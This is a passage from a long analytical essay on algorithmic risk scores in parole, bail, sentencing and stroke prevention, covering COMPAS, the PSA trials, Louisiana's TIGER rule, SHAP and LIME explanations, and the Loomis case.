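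Few older women with atrial fibrillation are in her position. *Stroke Risk Stratification in Incident Atrial Fibrillation* studied 3,370 people with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, whose average age was 80, and found that 3.2% of the women fell below 2 when the point for sex was removed. But some women with low scores do have strokes. Among the 161 stroke patients with atrial fibrillation in *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke*, 11 of 81 women and 1 of 80 men scored 1 or less without that point.

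Chance differences in the training data are also most likely to change the classification of patients near a threshold. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* proposes calculating, for each patient, how often models built from other samples would put them on the other side of the threshold. With a large dataset and a 10% threshold, this rarely happened unless a patient's predicted risk was very close to 10%.

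Riley, Collins and colleagues recommend in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025) that developers publish a range around each person's risk. They give the example of a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The usual calculation gives 5.1%, but averaging over the plausible versions of the same model gives 4.7%, so he would decline. The patients they consulted generally wanted to know about this uncertainty, though Riley and colleagues advise against presenting it to everyone by default. Such a range usually reflects only chance variation in one model's training data, so it would not have shown the English patients that another method with the same AUC could halve their estimated risk.

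## What can an explanation of a score tell a prisoner, a judge, a patient or a doctor?

A prisoner who learns that another model would have rated him low risk will want to know why this one didn't. He may want to check that the facts about him are right, learn the rule that turned them into a score, or find out what he could change to get a better result. He may also want to know whether the score is a good enough reason to keep him in prison. Patients can want any of these things too, and so can the judges and doctors who have to act on the scores. An explanation that meets one of these needs may not meet the others.

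### One prisoner and one patient

Someone who can see how a model makes its predictions can check whether a mistake in their record matters. The 45-year-old man with six earlier arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour, has 2 points on the table that Zeng and colleagues published, just enough for a prediction of arrest. If the misdemeanour arrest belongs to another man with the same name, anyone who has the table can see that the score should be 1 and that the prediction should change. The same correction makes no difference on the three-rule list from Florida, which predicts recidivism for anyone with more than three earlier offences, because he still has five.

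The table shows just as clearly that he can do nothing to improve his score, because all the items concern his past or his age. ProPublica reports that Louisiana's parole score, TIGER, also relies on factors prisoners can't change and ignores their efforts at rehabilitation. Explaining such a score more clearly won't help them, because the fault is in the choice of features.

The patient is the 72-year-old woman with hypertension, diabetes and a past transient ischaemic attack. If her doctor decides that the attack was really a migraine, her CHADS2 score falls from 4 to 2, and she drops from step 3 to the last step of Letham and colleagues' stroke list. Both models still put her risk well above the 1.5% threshold worked out earlier, so the mistake doesn't affect her treatment.

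It is harder for the patient to tell from either model what she could change to lower her risk. The list doesn't use her blood pressure, but lowering it would still protect her from a stroke.

| What the person wants | Point score or decision list | Black box with a post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|
| To check the facts | Anyone can see whether an error matters | Someone has to run the model again |
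| To know the rule | The whole rule fits on a page | An approximation |
| To learn what would change the result | Easy to work out for the score, but not for the real risk | A search can find changes that reverse the prediction, with the same limit |
| To judge whether the decision is justified | The rule shows what to argue about, but the reasons must come from the board or the doctor | The same, with less to argue from |

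### Glenn Rodriguez and his COMPAS form

Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in upstate New York, had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation when the parole board refused to release him in 2016. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017) attributes the refusal to his high COMPAS score. Rodriguez found an error in one of the inputs. But the company that makes COMPAS treats the weights as proprietary, so he couldn't show how the error had affected his score, and he couldn't persuade anyone to correct it. In 2017 he went back to the board with the same score and had to argue for release in spite of it. He succeeded and left prison in May.

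Rodriguez could see his answers but not the rule that turned them into a score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, conclude from his case that a prisoner needs to see both. Without the rule, nobody outside the company can tell whether the error kept Rodriguez in prison.

Errors like this are probably common, because the form is long. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 75% of forms with 137 questions will contain at least one error. About a quarter of forms will contain an error in the 28 items behind the violence score. At the same error rate, 9% of Public Safety Assessments (PSAs), which use nine facts, would contain an error.

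A simple scoring system doesn't prevent data entry errors. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which someone using a very simple system entered far too low a figure for a defendant's criminal history. The court released the man, and he murdered a bystander before his trial. Showing defendants the form will catch only mistakes that raise their scores, because they have no reason to report mistakes that lower them.

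Judges need the rule too, because they have information that the model doesn't use. In the Broward County records, a man charged with kidnapping had the lowest possible COMPAS score because he had no earlier charges, and COMPAS doesn't count the current one. A judge who knows this can consider the kidnapping separately, while a judge who thinks the score already covers it may treat the man as safer than he is. The PSA's violence total does include a violent current charge, so a judge who made an extra allowance for it would count it twice.

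### How SHAP and LIME divide the credit

A random forest with 500 trees is too complex for anyone to read as a rule. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, which tests the model from outside and estimates how much each feature contributed to one person's prediction. Two of the best-known methods are LIME and SHAP.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the person's record and runs the black box on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies most like the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They depend on how the program alters the record and how similar a copy has to be to count heavily, so two analysts can get different explanations of the same prediction.

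SHAP borrows a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. It starts from the average prediction for everyone, adds the person's features one at a time, and records how far each one moves the prediction. Because the result depends on the order, it averages over all possible orders. For *n* features, the credit for feature *i* is

Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

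where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, |S| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when the features in *S* have this person's values.

Suppose a black box uses only age and number of arrests, and gives these risks of a new arrest:

| | Under 40 | 40 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than five earlier arrests | 20% | 20% |
| Five or more | 90% | 50% |

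If a quarter of prisoners fall into each cell, the average prediction is 45%. The 45-year-old man with six arrests gets 50%, so SHAP has to account for a difference of 5 percentage points.

Adding his arrests first raises the prediction by 25 points, from 45% to 70%, the average for people with five or more arrests. Adding his age then lowers it by 20 points, to 50%. In the other order, his age lowers the prediction by 10 points, from 45% to 35%, the average for people aged 40 or over, and his arrests then raise it by 15 points, to 50%. The credit for each factor is its average effect over the two orders, which is +20 for his arrests and −15 for his age. The total is 45 + 20 − 15 = 50.

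With ten features there are more than 3.6 million orders, so programs use shortcuts or samples.

### What the credits leave out

These credits are exact, but they're easy to misread. The model would give the man a risk of 20% if he had fewer arrests, not the 30% a lawyer might infer by subtracting the 20 points credited to his arrests. For a man under 40 with the same record, the model gives 90%, not the 65% that removing the credit for age would suggest. The credits also depend on the comparison group. If SHAP compares him only with prisoners aged 40 or over, his age gets no credit and his arrests get 15 points instead of 20.

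A counterfactual explanation answers the lawyer's question directly by giving the smallest change to the record that would reverse the prediction, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have got the loan". For a prisoner, though, that change is often to something that has already happened.

An explanation can also describe a model correctly but be wrong about the world. In the imagined records of treated patients, an illness that doubles the risk of stroke seemed to lower it. SHAP would give that illness a credit of −0.2 points, because the model treats it as lowering the risk. Neither SHAP nor LIME can show whether a factor causes an outcome or only coincides with it, since both describe only what the model does with the data.

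An explanation can be wrong about the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, imagines a black box that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, a second model built to explain the black box could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule based on race. A defendant would then hear that he is high risk because he is Black, although the black box did not use race. Rudin suggests calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

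Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. Besides comparing error rates, its reporters fitted a regression to the scores and found that Black defendants scored higher than white defendants of the same age and record. The regression assumed that the score falls in a straight line with age. When Rudin and colleagues plotted the underlying scores against age, the lowest score at each age followed a curve. They subtracted their estimate of this curve and tried to predict the remainder. Including the defendant's race among the inputs reduced their best model's typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506.

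In "The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction", Rudin, Wang and Coker conclude that COMPAS probably depends on race only weakly once age and criminal history are accounted for. But they did not have defendants' answers to its questions about work, education or drug use, and they admit that nobody outside the company can check their reconstruction. Their finding does not change the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants, which ProPublica counted directly.

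### Must a model be readable?

Rudin argues that courts and hospitals should stop explaining black boxes and use readable models instead. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, who has no way of knowing. Readable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes when the inputs are a table of meaningful facts, so Rudin sees little to gain from that risk.

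Rudin considers a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The milder rule seems the better place to start, because it would show a county how much accuracy, if any, it gained by giving up clarity. Rudin notes that COMPAS, which is secret but not complicated, would probably count as readable if the company published it.

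Doctors often can't explain how their methods work. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that they don't wrong their patients by using such methods, as Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) recount in *What we owe to decision-subjects*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of how breast cancer spreads implied that they should remove as much tissue as possible, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. London would therefore ask for proof that a model is accurate at a specific task and that patients do better with it. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand could lead to more deaths.

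The two sides draw different lessons from a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as at lower risk than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers who found this took it as a reason to use a model whose weight for asthma they could see and correct. London replies that the prediction was right for patients who get the usual care, but that it is dangerous to use it to decide who needs care. A readable model may even add to that danger by leading doctors to treat its weights as causes.

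London is right about that, but someone first has to notice that the model has learned something odd. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that was picking up the word "portable" in the image, which showed what kind of machine had taken it. Rudin concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. Post-hoc explanations are more useful to a developer looking for faults across thousands of patients than to one patient who wants to know about her own risk.

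Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, have the same doubt about single patients and describe ways in which current methods fail when a doctor has to decide about one person. They recommend thorough testing, including on patients from elsewhere, and advise against requiring explanations from models in clinics. In the heart recordings, it was useful to learn that the network relied on the P-wave across many patients, because this suggested which strokes it was predicting. For one patient, though, a highlighted P-wave shows where the network detected something but not what it detected there. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability don't serve patients' interests either.

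In practice Rudin and London disagree less than their conclusions suggest. When the inputs are a few recorded illnesses, a short list predicts nearly as well as a random forest, so London has little reason to object to the list. No table of points can make full use of a heart recording, so Rudin's rule would allow a black box there if it predicted better. The Boston network barely passes that test, because its lead over the Framingham profile is small. It does not meet London's test, because its developers had not yet tried it on patients as they came in for care.

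### What does a parole board owe a prisoner?

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, begins with Josef K., whom the authorities in Kafka's *The Trial* arrest and execute without telling him the charge. He can't contest the decision, and he couldn't have avoided it by behaving differently. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. People have the strongest claim to it in institutions that hold power over them and they can't leave. Prisons are an obvious case, and a health service may be another if patients can't get a drug any other way.

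On this view, a parole board owes prisoners the rule and the reasons for it, so that they can object to either. It also owes them an account of what tends to help people like them succeed after release. That account has to come from research into causes, because SHAP credits can't supply it.

A rejection alone does not give an applicant enough information to challenge it. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs without getting any. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants would not have known they had anything to complain about.

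Vredenburgh would let an institution use a complex model if it gave people a simpler description of the rules. Such a description can be enough to reveal a mistake. For example, an Australian government program sent false debt notices to many people with seasonal work because it assumed that people on benefits earned the same amount in every fortnight of the year, and people could see this mistake from the general method alone. But Vredenburgh accepts that a false explanation is useless or harmful, and Rudin objects that nobody can be sure a simplified account of a black box is true.

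Grant and colleagues think that an explanation is only part of what a judge owes a defendant. A judge who decides bail by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant even if she tells him about the coin. She also owes him due consideration, which means deciding in a way that responds properly to his claims. If she uses a model and can't find out what rules it applies, she can't be sure that she is giving him due consideration.

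Grant and colleagues imagine a recidivism model that rates anyone named Aloysius as extremely high risk, whatever the other evidence. Because the name is so rare, the rule would hardly affect the model's accuracy and would never appear in a general description of how it works. A court would still have a reason not to use the model. The example is a problem for London's test of accuracy and for Vredenburgh's simplified descriptions, since the model could pass both. If the model were a points table, anyone could see the line for Aloysius. They don't think this settles every case, because a strong enough benefit could outweigh the duty.

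### Does London's argument work in court?

London's argument depends on proof of accuracy, which courts have trouble providing. A clinical trial can show that a drug prevents strokes even if nobody knows how it works. Courts can't observe whether the people they jail would have reoffended if released, so a court that gave up explanations in return for proven accuracy might not get that proof.

The argument also depends on the patient's position. She can accept a treatment that nobody fully understands because, unlike a prisoner with a high score, she stands to benefit and is free to refuse. If a board keeps a man in prison because of a score, it should be able to give him a reason that he can dispute. He can't dispute "the model is usually right", because that reason would be the same whatever he had done.

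Readable models have predicted crime about as well as black boxes, so a court rarely has to choose between accuracy and reasons. If black boxes were far more accurate, there would be a serious argument for using them, because a man who is in fact safe to release might prefer an opaque model that frees him to a clear table that doesn't. Judges are hard to read too, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations, much like post-hoc explanations. But a judge can be questioned and overruled on appeal, and a lawyer who wants to challenge a score in the same way needs to know the rule that produced it.

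It is uncertain how much a better explanation would improve judges' decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found large gaps in research on how judges respond to algorithmic advice, and the scores themselves seem to have had at most modest effects.

A parole board may also decide on grounds unrelated to the score. Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined 168 New York hearings that ended in a refusal. The sample was not representative, but in 85% of the hearings the prisoner had a low COMPAS risk for violence and arrest, and most of the refusals focused on the original crime. Even a full explanation of their scores would not have shown these prisoners why the board kept them in prison.

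## What changes when officials and doctors use the scores?

Most courts treat a score as advice that a judge can set aside, as New York's parole board often did. To learn how scores affect judges' decisions, researchers have to compare decisions made with a score and without one.

In simulations based on bail records from New York City, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut misconduct before trial, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. It could instead cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more misconduct, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report. However, the simulations let the algorithm make decisions that judges make in real courts.

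### Kentucky and Texas

Kentucky's judges could already see risk scores when a 2011 law required them to consider the scores and made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk. The economist Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Missed court dates and new arrests also rose. Judges then drifted back to their old habits, and more than half of the initial effect had gone by the beginning of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020), and nobody penalised judges for ignoring the scores.

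Stevenson told The Intercept that Kentucky's judges also interpreted the label "moderate risk" differently by race, taking it to mean low risk for white defendants but treating it as a warning for Black defendants. A score can therefore be calibrated for both groups and still widen the gap in how judges treat them.

In a large Texas county, the effect disappeared even faster. The county introduced its risk assessment policy overnight, so Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) could compare cases from just before and just after. Release without money bail rose by 6.5% and detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months.

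### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using a risk score for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s. The state wanted to keep a large share of low-risk offenders out of jail and prison, so anyone who scores below a cutoff is recommended for diversion, a sentence without jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who are nearly alike except for the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges still diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

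Stevenson and Doleac also measured the policy's overall effect by comparing offenders it covered with offenders it didn't, before and after it began. Judges imprisoned as many nonviolent offenders as before, but shifted prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones. If the scores had improved the judges' predictions, this shift should have reduced crime, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

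Age explains much of this. Young people reoffend most, so they get high scores, but judges have long given them shorter sentences because they consider young people less to blame. The policy raised young defendants' chance of jail or prison by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

These judges may have known that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still thought prison was the wrong sentence. A simulation that counts every such decision as a mistake will overestimate what an algorithm can add. In the 2024 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that the judges departed from the advice systematically, in ways that suggest they had other aims.

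Stevenson and Doleac found that imprisonment reduced reoffending for up to seven years. This is evidence against the idea that prison made high-risk people more likely to offend and so cancelled out the benefit of locking them up. Poor prediction is a more plausible explanation, because even under ideal conditions, a model explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

Statewide, the researchers found no sign that the score had widened the gap between Black and white defendants. But the gap did grow in the courts whose judges responded most to the score, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

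Virginia's separate score for sex offenders unintentionally lowered sentences overall, even though the guidelines allowed longer sentences for people with high scores and made no provision for shorter ones. Judges face far more criticism for releasing someone who then commits a serious crime than for imprisoning someone harmless. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges were more lenient with people who had low scores because they could put part of the blame on the score if someone reoffended.

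### Two randomised trials of the PSA

The studies so far rely on policy changes, which may coincide with other changes. By contrast, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score with real judges, in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. The printout recommended either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return.

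In the first 1,891 cases, judges released 74% of defendants without bail when they had the score and 75% when they didn't. These totals don't show that some decisions shifted toward release and others toward bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with the recommendation, including recommendations judges never saw. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, give similar figures for a trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decide from paperwork without a hearing.

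| | Dane, score hidden | Dane, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the advice | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Judge set bail when the advice was release | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Judge released when the advice was not release | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

In both Dane County and Utah, showing judges the score made about six more decisions in every 100 match the advice. The advice was harsher than the judges in Dane County and much more lenient than those in Utah, because each area has its own table of recommendations and judges' habits differ.

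The final results from Dane County confirm that the score changed some decisions. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, 45% were released without bail when the judge saw the score and 58% when the judge did not. But new arrests were about as common with the score (28% of cases) as without it (27%). The trial also found no significant difference in violence, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness.

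Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. First, the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where people with very different scores missed court at similar rates. Second, bail itself seems to have little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave better with bail than without it.

If the score changes the bail decision for 60 of 1,000 defendants, and bail changes the behavior of one person in 20, then roughly three of the 60 will behave differently. Some of the 60 will have lost bail while others gained it, so the effects partly cancel out. Even a perfectly accurate score could achieve little unless judges followed it more often and had a better option than bail.

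### Are judges wrong to ignore the advice?

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the recommendations in Dane County would have produced a higher error rate than the judges had, both for missed court dates and for violence, mostly because more people who didn't need cash bail would have been given it. Showing judges the score did not change their error rate.

Judges vary widely in how often they follow recommendations to release defendants. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15% of judges followed them less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. A defendant's chance of release therefore depends partly on which judge hears the case.

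Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, by Angelova and colleagues, in which a minority did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of misbehavior before trial. A court could use such findings to tell judges which facts deserve weight. Urging them to follow the score would also stop the good overrides.

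Some of the evidence is more favorable. A review of 22 studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite, found that places using risk assessment had somewhat less imprisonment and slightly less reoffending. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the better-designed studies in Virginia and Dane County found no clear benefit.

### Alerts for patients without treatment

Doctors can ignore a stroke score too. In the CDS-AF trial, published in 2018, Swedish researchers tested whether a reminder would help. They randomly divided all 43 primary care clinics in Östergötland county into two groups. In 22 clinics, the computer alerted the doctor when a patient with atrial fibrillation had a raised CHA2DS2-VASc score but no anticoagulant. After a year, 73.0% of patients in those clinics had the treatment guidelines recommend, compared with 71.2% in the others. After adjustment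 for differences between the clinics at the start, the alert's effect on that share was about 1.6 percentage points.

Strokes and similar events were no rarer in the clinics with the alert (49 per 1,000 patients) than in the others (47 per 1,000). This doesn't mean that the drug failed, because the alert led to only about 16 extra prescriptions per 1,000 patients. If those 16 people had a yearly stroke risk of 5% and the drug prevented two-thirds of strokes, it would prevent about half a stroke a year among them (16 × 0.05 × 2/3). A trial of about 15,000 patients could not detect such a small difference.

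The alert could do little to increase treatment, because about 70% of patients already had the recommended treatment. Doctors had probably discussed the drug with many of the others, who may have refused it or been prone to bleeding. A doctor who dismisses an alert, like a judge who overrules a score, may have relevant information that the model didn't include.

A reminder can do more where fewer patients have treatment. The AF-ALERT trial, published in 2020, covered 458 inpatients at a Boston hospital who had atrial fibrillation but no prescription for an anticoagulant. Ninety days later, 27.7% of patients whose doctors received an alert had a prescription, compared with 17.1% of the other patients. The alert group also had fewer strokes, and 1.2% had a heart attack, compared with 8.6% of the other group. But about 11 extra prescriptions per 100 patients can't prevent about seven heart attacks,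 so much of the difference in heart attacks must have another cause, such as chance.

More intensive help seems to change more prescriptions. In IMPACT-AF, a 2017 trial in Argentina, Brazil, China, India and Romania, researchers educated both patients and doctors and then gave the clinics regular feedback. Anticoagulant use rose from 68% to 80% in these clinics and from 64% to 67% in clinics that provided usual care. Strokes were about half as common in the clinics that received the help, though there were few in either group.

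### A score that decides: TIGER in Louisiana

In Louisiana, a risk score can now determine the outcome of a parole case. Researchers at Louisiana State University developed the score, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), with the state's corrections department. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that the aim was to identify the prisoners most likely to reoffend and give them extensive addiction counselling, therapy and job training.

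At first the score also helped people get out of prison. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) describes Andrew Hundley, who went to prison at 15 for murder. His low score supported his release on parole after 19 years. From 2018 the parole board considered the score along with everything else it knew about a prisoner. LSU links the tool to a fall in the prison population from more than 35,000 to fewer than 27,000, but the state had also made more prisoners eligible for parole in 2017, so the tool's contribution is unclear.

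LSU says TIGER is at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the tool it replaced. That would be unusually high, since the table that Zeng and colleagues built classified about 68% of released prisoners correctly. At 80% accuracy, TIGER would still misclassify one person in five.

In 2024 Louisiana's legislature abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after 1 August of that year. For most people already in prison, it made a low TIGER risk score a condition of getting a parole hearing. Seven national experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large groups of prisoners from parole consideration. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high score, although some of them could not have applied for parole anyway.

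Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70 who uses a wheelchair, is serving 20 years for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and joined a drug treatment programme. Two months before his hearing in September 2024, prison officials wrote to tell him that his moderate risk score had made him ineligible for parole.

The score depends on facts such as a prisoner's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole violations. Decades ago Alexander broke the terms of his parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and such violations count heavily. Nothing he does in prison can offset them. Age and illness usually make people less likely to reoffend, and a parole board could have considered both in Alexander's case.

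Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar record when he applied for parole in 2021. The prison warden praised his work on his addiction, and a board member asked, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober and working as a truck driver. Many people with a moderate score will never reoffend, so his success doesn't prove the score was inaccurate. A hearing lets the board try to judge whether a particular prisoner is one of those people.

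### Why did parole fall by 78%?

The board released 858 people in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 and 185 in the two years after, according to ProPublica and its partner Verite News. The score is only one cause of the drop. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in release fell from 48% to 26%. At the old rate, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases.

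Since August 2024, prisoners with moderate or high scores have not reached a hearing, so the score can't explain the extra refusals. Release now requires a unanimous vote. Before, a majority was enough in many cases. Landry has also appointed five of the board's seven members, and two of his appointees vote for release in about 21% of cases.

The fall in hearings has several causes too. Prisoners now need three years without a disciplinary offence, up from one. The board's executive director, Francis Abbott, also points out that the 2017 reforms had produced a temporary surge in parole. Once those prisoners had left, a larger share of the remaining population had committed violent or sexual crimes. The rule on scores applied for only about the last 17 months of Landry's two years.

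Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score. That is about 16 a month, compared with an overall fall of about 45 hearings a month between the two periods. The score's true effect is probably larger, because the count leaves out prisoners whose score kept them from getting a hearing date at all.

Landry argued that early release insults victims and returns violent criminals to their neighbourhoods. State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said that hopeless applications were delaying deserving ones, although the number of hearings had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, said the changes would improve public safety.

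Opponents note that 22.2% of people released on parole returned to crime within five years, compared with 40.3% of those who served their full sentence. The board chose the people it considered safest, so the difference doesn't show that parole prevents crime. But most of the prisoners the rule keeps in will eventually leave without parole supervision. The rule will reduce crime in the long run only if the extra years in prison prevent more crime than supervised release would have.

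### Outreach in Johnson County, Kansas

Johnson County uses a score for something close to TIGER's original purpose. The crisis team at its mental health centre can contact about 100 extra people a month, and the county wanted to reach those most likely to return to jail. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes a random forest that uses linked records from the jail, police, ambulances and health services to predict who will be booked into jail within a year.

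On past data, 82 of the 100 people with the highest scores went back to jail within the year. That was 12% better than ranking people by how often they had been in jail the year before. The county could still have found most of these people with the simpler ranking.

People at high risk won't necessarily benefit from a phone call. The researchers suspected that the people at highest risk might have problems too severe for a call to help. So they randomly assigned people with a history of mental health needs to either outreach or a comparison group, then chose people at high, medium and low risk from each. Staff phoned each person on the outreach list and then knocked on their door, without knowing the person's risk level. The comparison group could still use all the usual services.

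Contrary to expectation, the clearest benefits were at the top. The estimates for the high-risk group allow for differences in age, sex and history:

| Outcome within a year | Without outreach | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the county's mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | +3.9 to +17.7 |
| Arrested | 24% | −6.0 points | −13.3 to +1.3 |
| Booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 points | −12.5 to +5.1 |
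| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 | −25.1 to +1.5 |

Only the increase in care was clearly larger than chance would explain. The other three changes were in the hoped-for direction, but their intervals all included zero. For people at medium and low risk, the effects on arrests and jail were small and inconsistent.

The estimated 6-point fall in the arrest rate is also suspiciously large. Outreach brought about 11 more people in every 100 into care. If 24% of these extra patients would otherwise have been arrested, and care prevented all those arrests, the rate would fall by only 2.6 points. A 6-point fall would require that the extra patients were at much higher risk than the rest, or that many people found help elsewhere.

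Other features of the trial add to the uncertainty. The paper gives the number of participants as 3,221, but the groups it lists add up to 1,523, of whom 508 were at high risk. The arrest figures come from only two cities, which together have about half the county's population. The pandemic began during the follow-up year, when monthly jail bookings fell by about 40% and letters replaced home visits.

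The model also raised a question of fairness, because among people who did return to jail, it had selected white people for outreach at a 50% higher rate than others. Those it did not select missed an offer of help. The researchers found that they could close the gap in selection rates by using a different threshold for each group, without reducing overall accuracy.

### Who would the action help?

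The effect of a score depends on how often people follow it, what they do to the people it flags, and whether that action works. The Swedish alert concerned a drug that works but changed few prescriptions. In Dane County, the score changed few decisions, and the decisions it informed had little effect on anyone's behaviour. Louisiana removed all discretion, so the score mattered a great deal, but nobody has shown that this reduced crime.

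A more accurate risk score won't necessarily show whom an intervention would help, because it predicts only what will happen if nobody intervenes. Suppose 200 defendants each have a 40% chance of arrest without supervision. Supervision lowers that chance to 20% for half of them and doesn't change it for the others. All 200 get the same score, but supervision would prevent about 20 arrests in the first group and none in the second.

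Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that would take both possibilities into account. It would distinguish people who would stay out of trouble with or without bail, people who would be arrested either way, people whom bail would keep from offending, and people whom bail would make more likely to offend. A court would then decide how much good or harm bail does in each case. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without bail, so estimating these groups requires a randomised trial or very complete records of what the judge knew. The researchers have worked out the method but have not built such a score for courts to use.

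Doctors have less need than courts for separate evidence about whom an intervention helps. An anticoagulant prevents roughly two thirds of strokes whether a patient's risk is moderate or high, so the patients at highest risk usually gain the most from it. Courts can't assume that the people at highest risk will benefit most, and in Johnson County even the people who designed the outreach guessed wrong about whom it would help.

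## What does the law entitle people to know, and who answers for errors?

Few laws mention risk scores by name, so people who want to know how an official scored them, or want a mistake corrected, mostly have to rely on older rules about fair trials, personal data and medical consent. The leading US case on recidivism scores concerns COMPAS.

### Eric Loomis and the secret weights

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales, and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to incarcerate someone. The judge still cited the scores, the seriousness of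 the crime, and Loomis's history under supervision when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that the use of the scores violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS.

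Loomis mainly complained that he couldn't check whether the scores were accurate, because Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that the scores were wrong. Those options may be of little use without the weights, as Glenn Rodriguez found in New York.

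The judges didn't understand the score much better than Loomis did. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get" but had turned down Northpointe's offer to submit a brief.

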